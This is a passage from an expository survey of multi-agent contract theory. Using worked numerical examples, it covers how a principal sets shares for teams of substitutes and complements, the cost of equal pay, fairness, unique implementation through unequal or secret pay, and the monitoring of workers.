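Dütting and colleagues proved that in the principal's best team of substitutes, the square roots of the agents' costs add up to at most the square root of *f(S)*. This inequality shows how quickly large teams become unaffordable, and its proof covers any team of substitutes whose shares total at most 1. An agent's cost is his smallest share times his marginal contribution, so the square root of his cost is the square root of that share times the square root of his marginal contribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these products add up to at most the square root of the total of the shares times the square root of the total of the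 marginal contributions. This bound is at most the square root of *f(S)*, because the shares total at most 1 and the marginal contributions of substitutes total at most *f(S)*.

Suppose that *n* substitutes have the same cost *c*. Since *f(S)* cannot exceed 1, neither can *n* times the square root of *c*, so the team's total cost, *nc*, is at most 1/*n*. The owner can afford a team of ten only if its total cost is at most a tenth of the reward, and a team of a hundred only if it is at most one per cent. The ten searchers, whose total cost is 0.1, are exactly at the limit, so hiring all of them leaves the owner with nothing.

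This limit need not apply to complements, because their marginal contributions can add up to more than the expected reward. Each of the two piano movers adds 0.5 to the probability of success when the other works, so their contributions add up to 1, but together they succeed with probability only 0.75. If working costs each mover 0.1, each needs a share of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and the principal keeps 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 in expectation.

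### Whom the principal leaves out

A principal can lose by accepting free help, because one agent's work changes what the others must be paid. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, in *Free-Riding and Free-Labor in Combinatorial Agency*, found cases in which a principal gains by asking agents to reduce their effort even though the extra effort is free. Suppose a professional proofreader catches the mistake with probability 0.9 at a cost of 0.3. He needs a share of one third, and the author keeps 0.6. A friend then offers to check the page for free and would catch the mistake with probability 0.3. With both working, the chance of a clean page rises to 0.93. But the professional now adds only 0.63 instead of 0.9, so he needs a share of about 0.48, and the author keeps 0.49, which is less than without the friend's help.

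A talented agent may also be left off the team. In an example from Babaioff and colleagues, effort costs each agent 0.005 of the reward. An expert succeeds alone with probability 0.95. Two assistants each succeed alone with probability 0.01, but together they succeed with probability 0.99. Replacing one particular assistant with the expert raises this probability to 0.9901.

The principal nevertheless prefers the two assistants, who leave it about 0.98. Each is indispensable to the other, so each needs a share of only about 0.005. If the expert replaced one assistant, the other would add only 0.04 and need a share of about 0.125, leaving the principal about 0.86. The expert alone would leave it 0.945. A principal who could observe effort would never choose a less productive agent over a more productive one with the same cost. When effort is hidden, an agent is guaranteed to be preferred to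 another only if he is more productive and also raises his teammates' marginal contributions by more.

The same paper shows that if *n* agents are substitutes with equal costs, a principal who could see their effort would earn at most 2*n* times as much as one who could not, and in some cases at least *n*/2 times as much. For complements the ratio has no limit. The piano movers were cheap to motivate, but in the paper's examples each subtask can succeed without effort, so even complements earn rents. For some project values these rents are large enough that a principal who cannot see effort does no better by hiring the whole team than by hiring nobody, while one who can see it makes a large profit.

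Babaioff and colleagues note that if the principal observes an agent's effort only with probability *q*, it can still get him to work by paying him *c/q* whenever it catches him working and nothing otherwise. The author could check each proofreader's work one time in ten and pay him 1 if the check showed he had read carefully. Each reader would expect to receive 0.1, which equals his cost, and the author would keep the full surplus of 0.55 from two readers. But this requires a check that can prove who read carefully, and a contract based on it that a court would enforce.

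## What does it cost to pay everyone the same share?

The smallest share that will make an agent work rises with his cost and falls with his marginal contribution, so members of the same team usually need different shares. Chen, Castiglioni and Li (2025), in *Fair Team Contracts*, give an example in which the result looks unjust. A charity hires a writer and an illustrator to prepare a proposal for a grant worth 1. The writer's work adds 0.5 to the chance of success and the illustrator's adds 0.25, whatever the other does, and the work costs each of them 0.05. The writer therefore needs a share of 0.1 and the illustrator 0.2, and the charity expects to keep 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525. The writer contributes twice as much as the illustrator but gets half the share. After costs, he expects 0.025 and the illustrator expects 0.1.

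### Who gets more when effort can vary

This pattern depends on work being all or nothing. The charity pays each agent as little as it can for a fixed amount of work. If agents choose how hard to work, a principal also has to decide how much effort to pay for from each, and money may do more good where effort matters more.

In the model of Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2026), in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, the agents' efforts together determine the team's performance, and better performance makes success more likely. The principal again sees only the result and cannot fine anyone. The main theorem is a balance condition. Under an optimal contract, the product of three quantities is the same for every agent who receives any pay:

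- his productivity, which is how much performance rises if he alone works slightly harder;
- his centrality, which is how much performance rises in total when he has a slightly stronger reason to work, after his teammates have adjusted their efforts to his and to each other's;
- his responsiveness, which is how much extra effort a little more money buys from him.

If the product were larger for one agent than for another, the principal could move a little pay from the second to the first and get better performance for the same money. The new element is centrality, which reflects how teammates respond to an agent's effort. When one agent works harder, teammates whose efforts complement his also work harder, while those whose efforts substitute for his work less.

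In the simplest case, two risk-neutral agents each have an effort cost of *e²/2*, performance is *e₁* to the power 2/3 times *e₂* to the power 1/3, and the chance of success equals performance. With shares *s₁* and *s₂*, the first agent works until *e₁²* equals 2/3 × *s₁* × performance, and the second until *e₂²* equals 1/3 × *s₂* × performance. Performance is then (2*s₁*/3) to the power 2/3 times (*s₂*/3) to the power 1/3. For a given total of shares, this is largest when *s₁* is twice *s₂*, so the agent whose effort matters more gets the larger share. The principal does best by giving away half the reward, in shares of 1/3 and 1/6, and keeps 0.070 of the reward in expectation. With equal shares of 1/4, it would keep 0.066, about 5.5 per cent less.

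How unequal the shares should be depends on how easily one agent's effort can replace another's, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is 1 in the example. Dasaratha and colleagues find that if one agent's effort has twice the weight of the other's, his share should be 2 times as large at an elasticity of 1, 4 times at an elasticity of 2 and only about 1.4 times at an elasticity of 0.5. Equal pay is optimal if performance depends only on the weakest effort, while all the pay should go to the more productive agent if efforts add up.

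Links between particular people can matter as well. Suppose an editor, a reporter and a photographer are equally productive on their own, and each pair adds to performance the product of their two efforts times the strength of their link. The editor's link is 1 with the reporter and 0.8 with the photographer. In this case the balance condition has a simple form. For each paid agent, add up his teammates' shares, weighting each by the strength of the link. The sum must be the same for everyone. Solving these equations gives the following division of the agents' total pay:

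| Link between reporter and photographer | Editor | Reporter | Photographer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The reporter's share shrinks as his link with the photographer strengthens, because the photographer becomes worth paying and some of that money comes from the reporter. In a numerical version, Dasaratha and colleagues find that the reporter can end up worse off overall, which would give him a reason not to form a link that helps the team. To use these formulas, the principal must also know how strong the links are. Small errors do little harm when spillovers are moderate, but they can badly mislead a principal whose team has strong spillovers and nearly splits into separate groups.

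### One share for everyone

Many employers do not tailor pay to each person. Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2026), in *Equal-Pay Contracts*, call a contract equal-pay if all agents who receive a positive share receive the same one. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts*, study the same rule under another name. Both papers again assume that agents either work or shirk, though the first also lets each agent choose among several tasks. The principal still chooses whom to hire and the size of the common share, which must be large enough to motivate the hired agent who needs the most. Both papers measure the cost of equality as the worst-case ratio of the principal's best payoff with unrestricted shares to its best payoff with equal pay.

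If the charity must pay equal shares, it can pay each agent a share of 0.2 and keep 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, or hire the writer alone at 0.1 and keep 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Either way it loses 0.075, about 14 per cent of the 0.525 it kept when the shares could differ.

Ding and colleagues proved that, with two agents who are substitutes, the principal never earns more than 1.71 times as much with unrestricted shares as with equal pay. An example with an enthusiast and a specialist gets arbitrarily close to this limit. The enthusiast adds 0.41 to the chance of success and will work for almost nothing. The specialist adds 0.59 and needs a share of 0.29. With unrestricted shares, the principal hires both and keeps 0.71. With equal pay, it keeps about 0.41 whether it hires the enthusiast alone, the specialist alone, or both at a share of 0.29 each.

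The loss can grow without limit as the team gets larger, even when every agent contributes the same amount whatever the others do. Ding and colleagues show this with a team divided into grades. Suppose there are ten grades, with one agent in the first, two in the second, four in the third and so on, up to 512 in the tenth, which makes 1,023 agents in all. Each grade as a whole adds 0.1 to the chance of success and needs 0.025 of the reward, divided equally among its members. With unrestricted shares, the principal hires everyone, promises a quarter of the reward and keeps 0.75. With equal pay, hiring the single agent in the first grade means paying everyone 0.025:

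| Grades hired | Agents | Sum of shares | Chance of success | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.098 |
| 1 to 2 | 3 | 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.185 |
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 0.175 | 0.3 | 0.248 |
| 1 to 4 | 15 | 0.375 | 0.4 | 0.250 |
| 1 to 5 | 31 | 0.775 | 0.5 | 0.113 |
| 1 to 10 | 1,023 | 25.6 | 1 | −24.6 |

Skipping the first grade does not help, because the second grade is then in the same position relative to the third. Hiring part of a grade adds very little. The principal therefore keeps about a third of what it could have. Each further grade doubles the number of people who would have to receive the top share, so equal pay can cover only a few grades however many there are. Feldman and colleagues use a smoother version, in which the *i*-th agent's contribution and required share are both proportional to 1/*i*. In both constructions, the loss grows in proportion to log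 *n* / log log *n*, where *n* is the number of agents.

### How bad can it get?

For substitutes, Ding and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the principal loses by giving equal shares. Suppose the principal ranks the team it would hire with unrestricted shares from the largest share to the smallest, and splits it into groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It then hires only one group and gives every member the largest share in that group. They will still work, since substitutes never need a larger share when fewer others work. The group's shares add up to no more than the original team's, because each member can be matched with a different agent, ranked at or above the group's top member, whose original share was at least as large. The groups' separate rewards add up to at least the whole team's reward. With 1,023 agents there are ten groups, so at least one of them gives the principal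 at least a tenth of its original payoff.

This argument limits the loss to about the base-2 logarithm of *n*, slightly more than the loss in the worst known example. Ding and colleagues conjectured that the loss never grows faster than in that example, and Feldman and colleagues proved it by dividing the line into groups differently. They add agents to a group until paying all of them the group's top share would use up half the reward. If this produces *h* groups, each holds on average at most 1/*h* of the reward in original shares, so shares must fall by a factor of roughly *h*/2 from the top of one group to the top of the next. Over the whole line, shares can fall only by a factor of about *n*, because all shares below 1/(2*n*) go into a single group. Therefore (*h*/2) to the power *h* is at most about *n*, so *h* is at most on the order of log *n* / log log *n*.

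The proof of Feldman and colleagues extends beyond substitutes to any reward function that is the maximum of several additive ones, a class known as XOS, and to agents who choose among several tasks. But its bound includes a constant of 1,980, so the simpler bound of Ding and colleagues guarantees the principal more for any team that could exist.

Equal pay can cause much larger losses when the reward function is not XOS. A reward function is subadditive if two groups together never achieve more than the sum of what they achieve apart. Feldman and colleagues constructed a subadditive example in which the loss grows with the square root of *n*. With 10,000 agents, the expected reward is about 1 if all of them work. One agent needs a share of a quarter, and each of the others needs only 1/20,000, because the reward drops noticeably if anyone is missing. The principal can hire them all and keep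 about 0.25. Under equal pay, it would owe each of the 10,000 a quarter of the reward. If it leaves anyone out, the absence of one more agent lowers the reward much less, so the others each need a hundred times as much as before, or 1/200. The principal can then afford at most about 200 of them and keeps about 0.01.

### Looser forms of equality

Some organisations limit pay gaps without abolishing them. The Mondragon co-operatives in Spain, for example, have agreed ratios between the highest and lowest pay that range from 3:1 to 9:1. For two substitutes, Ding and colleagues found that the worst-case ratio of 1.71 falls to 1.5 if one share may be up to three times the other, and to 1.33 if it may be up to eight times. In large teams, a fixed limit on the pay ratio reduces the loss by at most a constant factor, so the limit must grow with the team to stop the loss from growing. If the top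 share may be up to the square root of *n* times the bottom one (100 times in a team of 10,000), the principal keeps at least a third of its unrestricted payoff once the team is large enough.

Chen and colleagues relax equality in another way, by requiring only that no agent envies another. Under the usual definition of envy, anyone with a smaller share envies anyone with a larger one, so only equal pay would qualify. But if an agent took over a colleague's larger share, that colleague might stop working. Chen and colleagues therefore consider what happens when two agents swap shares and everyone then reconsiders whether to work. A contract is fair if no such swap leaves either of the two better off.

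With shares of 0.1 and 0.2, the charity's contract fails this test. After a swap, the illustrator has only 0.1 and stops working. The writer, working alone with a share of 0.2, expects 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.05, twice what he expected before the swap. To remove his envy, the charity has to raise his share to 0.133, so that he expects 0.05 without a swap. It then keeps 0.5, compared with 0.525 for unrestricted shares and 0.45 for equal pay. The new contract sets a minimum share and pays more only to agents who need more. Chen and colleagues proved that the cheapest fair contract for any team of substitutes has this form.

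The test is stricter than it looks. In any fair contract for substitutes, the shares lie within a factor of two of each other, except possibly for one agent who could produce more than half the reward alone. A fair contract therefore never earns the principal more than about 1.445 times as much as the best equal-pay contract. The example that reaches this limit resembles the enthusiast and the specialist. One agent adds 0.445 and needs a share of 0.137, the other adds 0.555 and needs 0.308, and the principal keeps 0.555 with fair shares but 0.384 with equal pay. Equal pay can reduce the principal's earnings by a factor that grows with the team, so fairness in this sense can too. The test also doesn't ensure that agents who contribute more gain more. The writer still expects 0.05 after costs, while the illustrator, who contributes half as much, expects 0.1.

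Equal pay passes the swap test because everyone works toward the same result. When agents have separate tasks, equal pay can cause envy. In an example from *Algorithmic Fair Contracts* (2025), two tasks are worth the same but one takes twice as much effort. If both agents get a share large enough to make the harder task worth doing, the agent with the easier task earns a surplus and the other envies him. Unequal shares that just compensate each agent for his effort leave nobody envious.

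### Unequal pay for identical agents

So far equal pay has been costly because agents differ. Identical agents who either work or shirk need identical shares, like the two proofreaders at 0.4 each, so paying them equally costs nothing extra. Winter (2004) showed that a principal who wants to rule out equilibria in which people shirk may gain from paying identical agents unequally, but only if their efforts are complements. Yildirim (2023), in *Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams*, found a reason for unequal pay that applies when efforts are substitutes.

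In his model, a team searches for a single breakthrough, such as a new drug. Each agent chooses how intensively to search, and the chance of success at any moment depends on the sum of their efforts. When the breakthrough comes, everyone who was promised a bonus receives it, whoever made the breakthrough. Agents are therefore tempted to procrastinate and let the others make it. An agent's bonus has to compensate him both for his marginal cost of effort and for what he gives up by not waiting for the others.

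If agents are patient and their effort costs do not rise too steeply, the bonus an agent needs follows an S-shaped curve as effort increases. At low effort, each increase in effort requires a larger rise in the bonus than the last, because the agent can wait for others to do much of the work. At high effort, little is left for the others to do, so each increase requires a smaller rise. Two agents should never both be on the upper part of the curve, because the principal could move a little effort from one to the other and pay less for the same total. The cheapest team has either equal pay or one highly paid "leader" and a group of equally paid "followers".

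Suppose two agents discount the future at 10 per cent a year, effort *x* costs *x*^2.4/2.4 per year, and the principal wants a total effort of 0.9, which brings a breakthrough after about 13 months on average. Two equal agents, each working at 0.45, need bonuses of 2.66 each, or 5.31 together. A leader who works at 0.76 needs 4.65 and a follower who works at 0.14 needs 0.60, for a total of 5.25, which saves the principal about 1 per cent. If the exponent is 2.1, the saving is about 22 per cent, but the follower does practically nothing, so the principal is in effect hiring one person. Yildirim found that unequal pay is more likely to be optimal in smaller teams and when agents inspire one another's work. He also notes that unequal pay can arise without any waiting, but only for unusual cost functions and for reasons unrelated to free riding.

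### Why organisations choose equal pay anyway

In the first example, paying the leader a bonus almost eight times the follower's saves 1 per cent. Several of the reasons these papers give for equal pay would easily outweigh that saving. Chen and colleagues cite George Akerlof and Janet Yellen, who argued in 1990 that workers put in less effort when their wage is below what they think is fair. This section's models leave out such reactions. Chen and colleagues also note that most equal-pay laws cover only similar work, so they would apply much more to identical agents than to a writer and an illustrator.

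Other reasons for equal pay are institutional. Feldman and colleagues mention the rigid pay scales of civil services, schools and universities. Many universities also pay professors who win research grants a supplement that is the same fraction of salary for everyone. Ding and colleagues mention chain stores with standard hourly rates, and Suma Wholefoods, a British co-operative that pays all its workers equally because it regards each as a co-owner whose contribution is essential. But Ding and colleagues add that equal pay can drive away skilled workers who could earn more elsewhere, and that high performers may consider it unfair.

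The worst cases also require extreme differences between agents. In the team of 1,023, an agent in the first grade contributes 512 times as much as one in the tenth. If no member of a team of substitutes needs more than twice the share of any other, the principal can keep the more productive half of the team and pay everyone in it the largest share any member needs. Total pay is no higher than before, and that half produces at least half of the full team's reward.

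## What if everyone shirking is also an equilibrium?

When efforts are complements, shares that are just large enough for everyone to work may also allow everyone to shirk. Call the two piano movers Omar and Paul. They succeed with probability 0.75 if both work, 0.25 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Working costs each of them 0.1. The smallest sufficient shares are 0.2 each and leave their firm 0.45. Suppose the firm pays 0.21 to break the tie. Their expected pay minus cost is then as follows, with Omar's figure first:

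| | Paul works | Paul shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Omar works | 0.0575 and 0.0575 | −0.0475 and 0.0525 |
| Omar shirks | 0.0525 and −0.0475 | 0 and 0 |

Both working is an equilibrium, and everyone prefers it to both shirking. But both shirking is also an equilibrium, since neither man gains by working alone. Omar gains 0.005 by working if Paul works but loses 0.0475 if Paul shirks, so he should work only if he is more than 90 per cent sure that Paul will.

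Contract theorists call it partial implementation when everyone working is one of the equilibria, and unique implementation when it is the only one. Shares of 0.21 achieve only partial implementation, as does Holmström's target contract for partners.

### Paying identical movers unequally

To rule out joint shirking, the firm must make at least one mover want to work even if the other shirks. A mover who works alone adds only 0.25, so he needs a share of just over 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. If the firm gives Omar this share and tells Paul, Paul knows that Omar will work, so a share of just over 0.2 is enough to make Paul work too. Joint work is then the only equilibrium, and the firm keeps about 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. With equal shares, the firm would have to give each man just over 0.4 and would keep about 0.15.

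No cheaper pair of announced shares ensures that both men work. If neither share exceeded 0.4, both shirking would be an equilibrium, and a mover with a share below 0.2 never works. So although Omar and Paul do the same work at the same cost, Omar expects to gain 0.2 after costs and Paul 0.05.

Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2004, proved that this pattern is general. Suppose that *n* identical agents each have an effort cost of *c*, and that the chance of success, *p(k)*, depends only on how many of them work. The theorem has two parts:

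- Every cheapest contract that makes work the only equilibrium gives all *n* agents different shares if, and only if, each additional worker adds more to the chance of success than the one before him.
- Equal shares are among the cheapest if, and only if, the last worker to join adds no more than any earlier one.

The proof for complements ranks the agents.

1. Everyone shirking must not be an equilibrium, so some agent must be willing to work alone. His share must be at least *c*/(*p*(1) − *p*(0)).
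2. Now suppose that he works and the others shirk. This must not be an equilibrium either. He has no wish to stop, so somebody else must want to join him, and that agent's share must be at least *c*/(*p*(2) − *p*(1)).
3. The same argument applies at every stage. Agents who have already joined still want to work, because their contributions grow as others join.

These shares, plus a tiny amount to break ties, are also enough to get everyone to work. The top-ranked agent works whatever the others do, the next agent works because he knows the first will, and so on down the ranking.

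Suppose three agents each have a task that always succeeds if they work and succeeds half the time if they shirk. The project succeeds only if all three tasks succeed, and effort costs each agent 0.05 of the reward.

| Rank | Teammates sure to work | What the agent adds | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The shares add up to 0.7, so the principal keeps 0.3. With partial implementation, the principal would pay each agent 0.1 and keep 0.7. Equal shares of 0.4 would add up to 1.2, more than the project is worth.

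Tiny differences between agents can determine who gets the top share. Winter (2024), in lecture slides also titled *Incentives and Discrimination*, gives an example with three agents whose effort costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The cheapest rewards are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004, respectively. The agent with the lowest cost gets the largest reward because the principal has to pay the top agent eight times his cost.

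By the same logic, agents who differ a good deal may receive equal pay. If Paul's cost were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the firm would still rank Omar first, and both would need a share of 0.4. In *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents*, Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan (2023) worked out exactly how productivity must fall from one agent to the next for equal rewards to be optimal. They apply this to American professional basketball, where each player on the 2021–22 championship team received the same playoff bonus of $371,233, although base salaries follow productivity closely. The productivity pattern that would make equal bonuses optimal is close to the real one. But a smooth decline across fifteen players is not hard to match, and teams might pay equal bonuses because players think them fair.

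### Keeping the ranking secret

Paul works for 0.2 only because he knows about Omar's 0.4, and most firms don't tell their employees what their colleagues earn. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2021) showed that a principal who makes offers privately can get the same effort for less money while paying identical agents equally.

Suppose the firm tosses a coin to decide whether to offer Omar a share of just over 0.4 or just over 0.2. Paul knows about the toss but not its result. Omar is certain to work if he gets the high share, which happens half the time. Even if he shirked whenever he got the low share, Paul's effort would add 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 on average, so a share of just over 0.1/0.375 ≈ 0.267 is enough to make Paul work. Since Paul works, Omar also works when he gets the low share. The shares add up to about 0.567 on average instead of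 0.6, and the firm keeps about 0.325 on average.

The firm saves money because the share a mover needs falls more and more slowly as he becomes more confident that his partner will work. He needs 0.4 if he is sure his partner will shirk, 0.267 if he thinks the odds are even, and 0.2 if he is sure his partner will work. The first step saves 0.133 and the second only 0.067. The firm therefore pays less in total when both movers think the odds are even (0.533) than when one is sure his partner will work and the other is sure his partner will shirk (0.6).

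To do this, the firm can use numbered cards. It draws a number from 1 to 10 at random, then gives one mover the card with that number and the other mover the next card up. It doesn't tell either mover who has the lower card. The firm offers just over 0.4 to the holder of card 1, just over 0.2 to the holder of card 11 and just over 0.267 to the holder of any other card.

- A mover with card 1 works whatever the other does.
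- A mover with card 2 knows that the other is equally likely to have card 1 or card 3. At least half the time his partner is sure to work, so 0.267 is enough.
- A mover with card 3 relies in the same way on the holder of card 2, and so on up to card 10.
- A mover with card 11 knows that the other has card 10 and will work, so 0.2 is enough.

Each mover gets 0.267 nine times out of ten, and the firm keeps 0.345 on average. With a longer run of numbers, the two special cards come up less often, and the firm's payoff approaches (1 − 0.533) × 0.75 = 0.35.

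For identical agents, Halac and colleagues' general formula sets each bonus at the agent's cost divided by his average contribution across all possible places in the ranking. These contributions add up to the total gain in the chance of success, so each of *n* agents gets *nc*/(*f*(*S*) − *f*(∅)). For the movers this is 2 × 0.1/0.75 ≈ 0.267, as above. For the three agents in the table, it is about 0.171, and the principal keeps 0.486 instead of 0.3. Halac and colleagues proved that no contract under which each agent learns his own bonus can do better, and that any lasting pay gap between identical agents costs the principal money.

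When costs differ, the principal gives the agent with the higher cost both a larger bonus and more reason to expect that the others will work. If the movers' costs are 0.1 and 0.2, the bonuses are about 0.32 and 0.46, slightly less in total than the 0.8 that public offers would require. Secrecy helps these two as long as the higher cost is less than four times the lower. If the project always fails without effort and the agents' costs are similar enough for the principal to keep the whole ranking uncertain, the bonuses add up to the square of the sum of the square roots of the costs, divided by *f(S)*. The principal can then afford the team exactly when the square roots of the costs add up to at most the square root of *f(S)*, the same condition as for teams of substitutes.

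Under this scheme, a mover with card 10 works for 0.267 only if he trusts the holder of card 9 to have worked through the same reasoning, and so on down to card 1. The agents also earn less in total than they would with public offers, though Halac and colleagues note that workers who dislike risk might prefer equal bonuses anyway.

### Pay transparency

The scheme depends on secrecy. Halac and colleagues show that if agents can prove to one another what they have been offered, there is an equilibrium in which everyone does and the principal does no better than with public offers. They suggest that this may be why many American employers discourage or forbid staff from discussing their pay. It would also mean that rules requiring firms to reveal pay could increase inequality between identical workers.

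The firm can do better still if it is willing to leave the movers unsure of their own pay. Suppose it secretly puts each mover in group A with probability 0.1 and in group B otherwise. A mover in group A gets 0.4, and a mover in group B gets 2 if his partner is in group A and nothing otherwise. A mover in group B then works because there is a one-in-ten chance that his partner is in group A, in which case the partner is sure to work and the bonus is 2. The firm pays each man 0.22 on average, and with smaller probabilities it can get as close as it likes to the minimum of 0.2. But nearly one time in five the movers are in different groups, and the firm owes 2.4 in total for a move that is worth 1 to it.

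Yuan (2026), in *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, found a way for a firm to make public offers and pay agents equally at nearly the minimum cost. For the movers, the firm could let Omar publicly choose between two contracts. If he picks "collaborate", he and Paul each get a share of 0.21. If he picks "monopolize", he gets 0.62 and Paul gets nothing.

If Omar monopolises, Paul shirks, and Omar's best response is to carry the piano alone, which gives him 0.62 × 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.055. If he collaborates and then shirks, he gets at most 0.21 × 0.25 = 0.0525, so he would never choose "collaborate" intending to shirk. Paul can work this out, so when Omar collaborates, Paul works as well. Omar then gets 0.0575, which is more than he gets from the monopoly. He therefore never chooses the monopoly, and the firm keeps 0.58 × 0.75 = 0.435. In larger teams, all but one of the agents make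 this choice, and the highest-ranked agent who asks for the monopoly gets it.

However, this relies on Paul taking Omar's choice as a sign of what Omar will do next. If both men expect everyone to shirk after "collaborate", Omar takes the monopoly, which is also an equilibrium. Yuan rules it out because it would be foolish for Omar to collaborate and then shirk, but Winter's stricter standard does not.

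Yuan sees a similar signal at Buffer, a social media company that publishes everyone's pay. Employees can choose about 30 per cent more equity or an extra $10,000 in salary, and by February 2026 about three quarters had chosen equity. They may have wanted to show commitment, or just thought the equity was worth more.

### Monitoring

If a principal needs work to be only one of the equilibria, observing the agents more closely may be worth nothing to it. Halac, Kremer and Winter (2021), in *Monitoring Teams*, show this for a principal who sees only whether all the tasks in a group have succeeded. They then show that monitoring becomes valuable once work has to be the only equilibrium. Suppose that there are four agents with an effort cost of 1, and that each agent's task always succeeds if he works and succeeds half the time if he shirks. The principal's total expected pay is:

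| What the principal observes | Work is one equilibrium | Work is the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| All four tasks together | 8 | 30 |
| Three tasks together, one separately | 8 | 16 |
| Two pairs | 8 | 12 |
| Each task separately | 8 | 8 |

An agent in a smaller group has fewer colleagues who might shirk. The cost of reassuring him grows exponentially with the size of the group, so groups should be as equal in size as possible. They should also mix agents with high and low costs. If two of the four agents had a cost of 2 instead of 1, mixed pairs would cost the principal 16 and pairs of similar agents would cost 18. The constant 8 depends on the model. For example, the owner of the lost ring gained a lot from learning who had found it, even though searching was already an equilibrium.

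Agents can also monitor one another. Gershkov and Winter (2014), in *Formal vs. Informal Monitoring in Teams*, found that when efforts are complements, monitoring by colleagues can replace some of the principal's monitoring. Park and Song (2025), in *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams*, showed that nobody has to monitor. Suppose each mover can watch the other at a cost of 0.01 and will get proof if the other shirks. The firm gives each mover a share of 0.21, plus 0.55 if he proves that the other shirked, and pays only if the piano arrives.

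If Omar expects Paul to shirk, he does best to work and watch, since (0.21 + 0.55) × 0.25 − 0.11 = 0.08. If he expects Paul to work, he does best to work without watching. Shirking is never his best choice, whatever he expects. So both men work, neither watches, and the firm never pays the bonus. The bonus has to depend on success, because otherwise a mover could shirk and still collect it by reporting his partner.

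The scheme needs hard proof of shirking, and in this example it also gives the agents a reason to collude. If Paul shirked on purpose and let Omar report him, they would expect 0.1325 between them, compared with 0.115 if both worked.

In research and engineering, often only someone working on a similar problem can judge whether a colleague's work is sound. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) models a principal who can judge only work close to their own expertise. The cheapest contract that makes effort the only reasonable choice arranges the agents in a chain. The principal evaluates the agent whose task is closest, and each agent's findings then help to evaluate the next. The contract never uses even an informative report to evaluate someone earlier in the chain, because agents who checked each other could all shirk together. Evaluating distant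 tasks is expensive, so the principal assigns too much work close to what they already know. Assigning tasks at random and in confidence reduces this bias, because each agent then has to allow for the chance that someone nearby can check their work.

### When only the agents know what needs doing

In all these models, everyone knows that every agent's work is needed. But in *Pay to Quit* (Park and Sohn, 2026), specialists check the parts of a finished product before its release, and each privately learns whether his part has a defect. The principal sees who takes part in the repairs, but not who actually repairs anything.

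Suppose a product has two parts, and repairing a part costs its specialist 0.1. The product succeeds with probability 1 if both parts are sound, 0.5 if only one is, and 0.25 if neither is. If the principal rewards only specialists who participate, both participate even when they have nothing to repair, so participation doesn't reveal whether a part needs repair. The principal then has to pay Winter's shares, which are again 0.4 and 0.2.

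Park and Sohn's solution is to pay slightly more for opting out than for taking part, again only if the product succeeds. A specialist whose part is sound opts out, and so does anyone who would only have pretended to repair his. Whoever takes part must therefore be working. The principal can then offer the top-ranked specialist 0.4 only when his colleague opts out, and 0.2 otherwise. If each part is sound half the time, the shares add up to 0.5 on average instead of 0.6. If each is sound nine times out of ten, they add up to 0.58. Guaranteeing work costs more when products have fewer defects, because fewer specialists take part and thereby prove that they are working.

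Even a single worker can face two equilibria if other people's beliefs affect his rewards. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) deals with an employee who works partly to impress future employers. A bonus just large enough to make him work when the market expects him to may also allow an equilibrium in which he sometimes shirks.

### Is uniqueness too much to ask?

With public offers, the firm gives up a third of its payoff when it moves from partial to unique implementation, which excludes an outcome that Omar and Paul also want to avoid. Experiments can show how often that outcome occurs in real teams, but theorists have also questioned whether it is reasonable to require unique implementation.

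One objection is that the movers can talk to each other. If both planned to shirk, they would gain by agreeing to work instead, and neither would then gain by breaking the agreement. Winter showed that when returns are increasing, equal shares at the minimum level are enough if the principal can ignore outcomes that some group of agents would want to leave together. Yuan replies that this assumes a strongly cooperative culture.

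The problem is also smaller if one agent can see what another has done. Suppose Omar lifts first and Paul watches him. With a share of just over 0.2, Paul works if Omar works and shirks if Omar shirks. Omar's choice therefore decides whether the chance of success is 0.75 or 0, so he needs a share of only 0.1/0.75 ≈ 0.133. The firm keeps about 0.5, more than it could under partial implementation when the two men choose at the same time.

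In *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, Heijmans (2023) questions the assumption that players might hold any belief about what others will do. In his model, nobody knows exactly how valuable a joint project is, and each player has only a slightly inaccurate private estimate. This small uncertainty leaves a single equilibrium. With two players, each joins if joining would be worthwhile given a 50% chance that the other joins. Suppose that joining costs each player 10 and that each gains 12 if both join. A planner who had to rule out every pessimistic belief would pay one player the full 10, while Heijmans's planner pays each player 4. The offers are equal and public, and neither is large enough to make joining worthwhile if the other player stays out.

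Heijmans's planner pays people for joining, whether or not the project succeeds, so his result does not apply directly to the movers. But we can apply the same test to them. At even odds, each man needs a share of 0.267, the same share the secret scheme pays. With shares of 0.21, both would shirk.

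## Can one contract do well in every equilibrium?

The piano movers had a bad equilibrium because their efforts were complements. When efforts are substitutes and each agent can only work or shirk, as with the proofreaders, the principal can avoid bad equilibria at almost no extra cost. It pays each member of its chosen team slightly more than the smallest share that makes work an equilibrium, and pays nobody else.

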